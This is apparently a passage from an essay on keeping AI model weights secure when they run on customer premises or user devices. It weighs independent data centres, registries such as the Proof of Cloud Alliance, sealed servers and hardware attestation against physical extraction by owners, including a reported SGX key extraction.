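An independent data centre is a reasonable compromise for customers who mainly want to keep their text away from the provider. But the data centre's staff could then use the same physical attacks to get at the customer's documents, a risk that doesn't arise when the customer keeps the machine.

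The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, could be a model for supervising other sites. As Sakurai describes it, the members keep a shared, signed registry that links processor identifiers to physical locations. Registration can involve tamper-evident radio beacons, the TPM method and in-person inspection of the machine by members. A majority of members must approve each addition. This is expensive, but it suits participants who don't trust one another.

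A provider could ask for similar supervision on a customer's premises, with an independent inspector sealing the server and returning to check it. A broken seal would be useful evidence in a contract dispute, and the risk of being caught might deter an established bank or hospital. But if someone copied the weights before the inspector returned, the inspection would not undo the leak. Preventing a leak requires guards or locks that the customer can't override, so in practice the provider would have to run a small, secure data centre inside the customer's building.

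Existing commercial deployments don't go that far. Customers maintain the hardware for connected Gemini themselves. Google requires secured rooms for the air-gapped version, which protect against outsiders and perhaps most employees. The public documents don't describe any physical barrier that would stop the customer organisation itself from attacking the server.

Even costly supervision is impractical for ordinary users' devices, because there are millions of laptops and phones to guard. An ownership certificate would only confirm that the machine belongs to the user, who is the possible attacker. If one user in 100,000 extracted the weights each year, a model on a million devices would almost certainly leak within a year.

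Owners can also leave protections off. In March 2026, a researcher reported extracting an SGX key from an Intel Gemini Lake machine. Intel (2026) replied that the researcher had physical access to the test machines, which lacked the latest mitigations and the write protection that manufacturers are supposed to set. Genuine attestation can help a broker reject outdated machines, but it doesn't force owners to maintain them. A user who extracts a key from one neglected machine may be able to forge the evidence the broker relies on.
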